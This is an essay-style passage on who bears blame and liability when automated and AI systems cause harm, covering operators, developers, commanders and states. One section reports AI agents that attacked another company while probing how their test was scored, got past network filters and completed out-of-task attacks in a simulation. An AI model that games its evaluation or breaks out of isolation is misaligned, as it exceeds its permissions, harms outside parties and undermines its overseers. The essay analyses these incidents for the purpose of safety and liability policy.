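Investigators can find real negligence and still blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator takes the blame for failures they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

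Elish discussed Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They put the aircraft into a stall, and all 228 people on board died. Much of the press coverage focused on their mistakes, but the automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and it handed over control when the instruments were least reliable.

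The prosecution after Uber's crash in Tempe fits this pattern, since only the operator faced charges. She was still clearly negligent by Hand's test, because putting down her phone would have been no burden. But Uber could also have checked its operators' videos with little effort, so both can be at fault for the same death.

Civil courts can divide responsibility in such cases. Hand's court made three companies each bear a third of the loss from the barge's sinking. A criminal trial decides whether each defendant is guilty, and if prosecutors charge only the operator, the jury does not rule on the managers' guilt.

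Elish's argument shows a danger in human-in-the-loop rules. An organisation can satisfy such a rule by hiring someone to approve 1,000 recommendations a day, then blame that person for the six errors that got through. A fair rule would hold the organisation responsible for the task it set. If experiments show that attention fades within 35 minutes, a manager who schedules a four-hour watch without a break should bear much of the blame for what the operator misses.

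### Programs that pursue goals nobody intended

The strongest challenge to the view that a disaster would come from human negligence is that some programs work towards a result nobody asked for. Such a program need not be conscious or hostile. It has a goal, in a practical sense, if it keeps finding new ways to reach the same result when someone blocks the old one. Unlike a jammed valve, an AI agent does this when it looks for another way past a network filter.

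According to METR, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mainly trying to understand how their test was scored. Samuel was right that such a goal comes from people, who wrote the test and trained the agents to do well on tasks. But nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company, and OpenAI identified them only after the attack had ended. This is much closer to Wiener's warning about a machine that pursues a poor imitation of its makers' purpose faster than they can follow.

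Staff should have isolated the test properly, as a defender of the negligence thesis can point out, but the poor isolation doesn't explain why the systems being tested attacked. A coolant program on the same badly isolated network would have sent valve commands that no computer at Hugging Face would have acted on.

A simulation by the UK AI Security Institute helps to separate the two causes. In it, GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards completed an attack outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an older model. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests, ten of which have a gap in their isolation, and the agents behave as they did in the simulation. The older model would cause about 0.6 incidents and the newer one about 2.9, more than four times as many, although the staff are equally careful in both cases. To keep the number of incidents from rising, the staff would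 have to reduce the number of tests with gaps from ten to about two.

These figures come from one simulated scenario, so the real ratio could be very different. Still, they show that the negligence thesis explains an incident when we can identify a precaution that people should have taken given what they knew. If we count the attack itself as proof that someone was careless, the thesis only relabels the incident, because no possible event could count against it. In Hand's terms, a program's tendency to attack is part of *P*, and engineers can learn about that tendency only by studying the program.

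Ordinary safety calculations are also less reliable when a program has an unintended goal. Suppose each route through a barrier has a 1 per cent chance of being open. A random fault that takes one route gets through 1 per cent of the time, but a program that tries 100 independent routes finds at least one open 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A barrier that is good enough against random faults may therefore be far too weak against a program that searches for gaps.

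The 2026 incidents show that a program can do serious damage while pursuing a narrow goal its developers did not intend, but they do not show that any program has a lasting plan to harm people. Which safeguards are best depends on which explanation is right.

| Explanation | Safeguards it favours | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Clear duties, known precautions and penalties for leaving them out | Faults that nobody could reasonably have foreseen |
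| Complex, tightly coupled systems (Perrow) | Fewer connections, slower processes and sometimes no system at all | Warnings that managers ignored |
| Blame shifted to the operator (Elish) | Duties on designers and managers, and tasks that a supervisor can actually do | Operators who really were careless |
| Unintended goals | Barriers that withstand a determined search, and tests of what the program does when one is open | The reasons why a barrier was open |

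These safeguards are mostly compatible. A one-way data link protects against both random faults and a program trying to escape, and a manager can be legally responsible for installing it. The main conflict is between Perrow's preference for simplicity and the wish to add another monitor after each incident. A physical interlock is often the best compromise, because it adds few interactions and works regardless of why the program sent the command.

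### The responsibility gap

Even if people cause most disasters, it may be hard to say who is responsible for one. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour. Neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can fully predict what it will learn. Matthias concluded that perhaps nobody can fairly be held responsible for what the machine does.

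Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He asked who could be blamed when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. He argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong target, or to blame the commander, who did not choose the target. He thought blaming the machine was pointless because it can't suffer and so can't be punished. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to answer for each wrongful death, so he thought using such weapons was unethical.

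Several philosophers have rejected this conclusion. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that weapons can have acceptable failure rates, as bridges do. If an extraordinary storm destroys a bridge built to a reasonable standard, there may be nobody to blame, but this doesn't show that building bridges is wrong. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that existing ways of holding people to account are flexible enough to cover learning machines.

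The critics have the better argument about experimental systems. Responsibility doesn't require someone to predict the exact event. A person who releases a tiger in a playground can't predict which child it will attack, but is still responsible for the attack. Similarly, a commander who uses a weapon nobody has properly tested knows it may attack the wrong target. A responsibility gap is more plausible when a weapon passed serious tests and then failed in a way nobody could have foreseen. The practical question then is who should compensate the victims.

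### Claims against makers

The same argument appears in civil law. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) warns that AI systems can act in ways their developers did not explicitly program or entirely foresee, which makes existing law harder to apply. But a claimant normally has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that a 2025 California law prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system's autonomy frees them from liability.

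Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for claims against AI developers. Negligence covers a model that escapes during a company's internal tests, whereas product liability may not, because the company has not sold or distributed anything. He also proposes that courts let a jury find a developer negligent from the AI's behaviour alone, if the same behaviour by a person would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong. This would help victims who cannot find independent experts to explain what the developer did wrong. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful.

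Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the threat of a lawsuit can discourage developers from investigating risks, since their findings might become evidence against them. The threat also works badly for losses larger than the company can pay. Suppose the company with the test rig is worth $100 million. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion accident can cost its owners at most $100,000 on average, because the company would be bankrupt after the first $100 million. The law still requires the $200,000 isolation, but the owners save money by leaving it out. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators to check such risks in advance.

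Nuclear law deals with part of this problem through insurance. The main international conventions make the operator of a nuclear plant pay for an accident regardless of fault, so victims don't have to prove whether a learning program, a valve or a worker was to blame. The conventions also require the operator to have financial cover. In the United States, private insurance and a shared industry fund provide about $16 billion per accident.

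The European Union has taken a similar approach to ordinary products. It abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025, but its revised rules on defective products treat software as a product and don't require proof of fault. They cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

Makers of US weapons have much more protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a military helicopter, the Supreme Court held that a contractor is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This defence is less certain for a learning program, because no specification covers everything that a target-recognition network should do. A court would have to decide whether a required score on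 a set of test images counts as a reasonably precise specification.

### Commanders

A commander who intentionally kills civilians with an autonomous weapon is guilty of a war crime, as with any other weapon. Guilt is harder to establish if the commander expected the attack to be lawful. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, so negligence is not enough. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, but not negligence, as grounds for convicting someone of unlawful attacks on civilians.

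Commanders can be responsible for crimes by their subordinates if they should have known about them and failed to act. This rule does not easily cover weapons such as drones, which are not subordinates and can't commit crimes because they have no criminal intent. The rule would apply if an officer under the commander's control deliberately misused a drone.

Even with ordinary weapons, it can be hard to prosecute people for fatal mistakes. In October 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military found that the crew had mistaken the hospital for a nearby building held by the Taliban. It disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges because it concluded that nobody had intentionally attacked a hospital. If a target-recognition program had made the same mistake, prosecutors would have found it even harder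 to prove intent.

Military discipline can apply to conduct that war-crimes law does not cover. For example, the US military can punish service members for negligently failing in their duties. This could include a commander who ignored a drone's approved time limit or sent it into conditions in which it had not been tested. But the commander's own military decides whether to bring such a case, and foreign victims have no control over that decision.

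### States and "war torts"

A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, even if they exceed their orders. It can't avoid this responsibility by blaming an autonomous weapon that its forces launched. But the state is responsible only if the attack broke international law, and a reasonable mistake about a target often doesn't. Sovereign immunity also usually prevents victims from suing a foreign state for its military actions.

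Compensation therefore tends to depend on politics. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims under a 1996 settlement with Iran's government, but it did not admit legal responsibility.

In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could seriously violate the law of war without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so no one would have committed a war crime. She proposed that states pay for such violations whether or not anyone was at fault. Prosecutors could still charge individuals who had committed crimes.

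This proposal addresses the responsibility gap, because victims would not need to find a guilty programmer or commander. It also places the cost on the organisation that chose the weapon and can best afford to test it. Its main weakness is enforcement, because states would have to accept the rule, agree on who decides the claims, and hand over records that many would prefer to keep secret.

The effect on military decisions might also be small. Suppose a drone wrongly kills one civilian in every 1,000 attacks, and the state must pay $1 million for each death. The payments would average $1,000 per attack, which is minor if each drone costs $100,000. They would help the victims' families but give a rich military little financial reason to buy a safer weapon.
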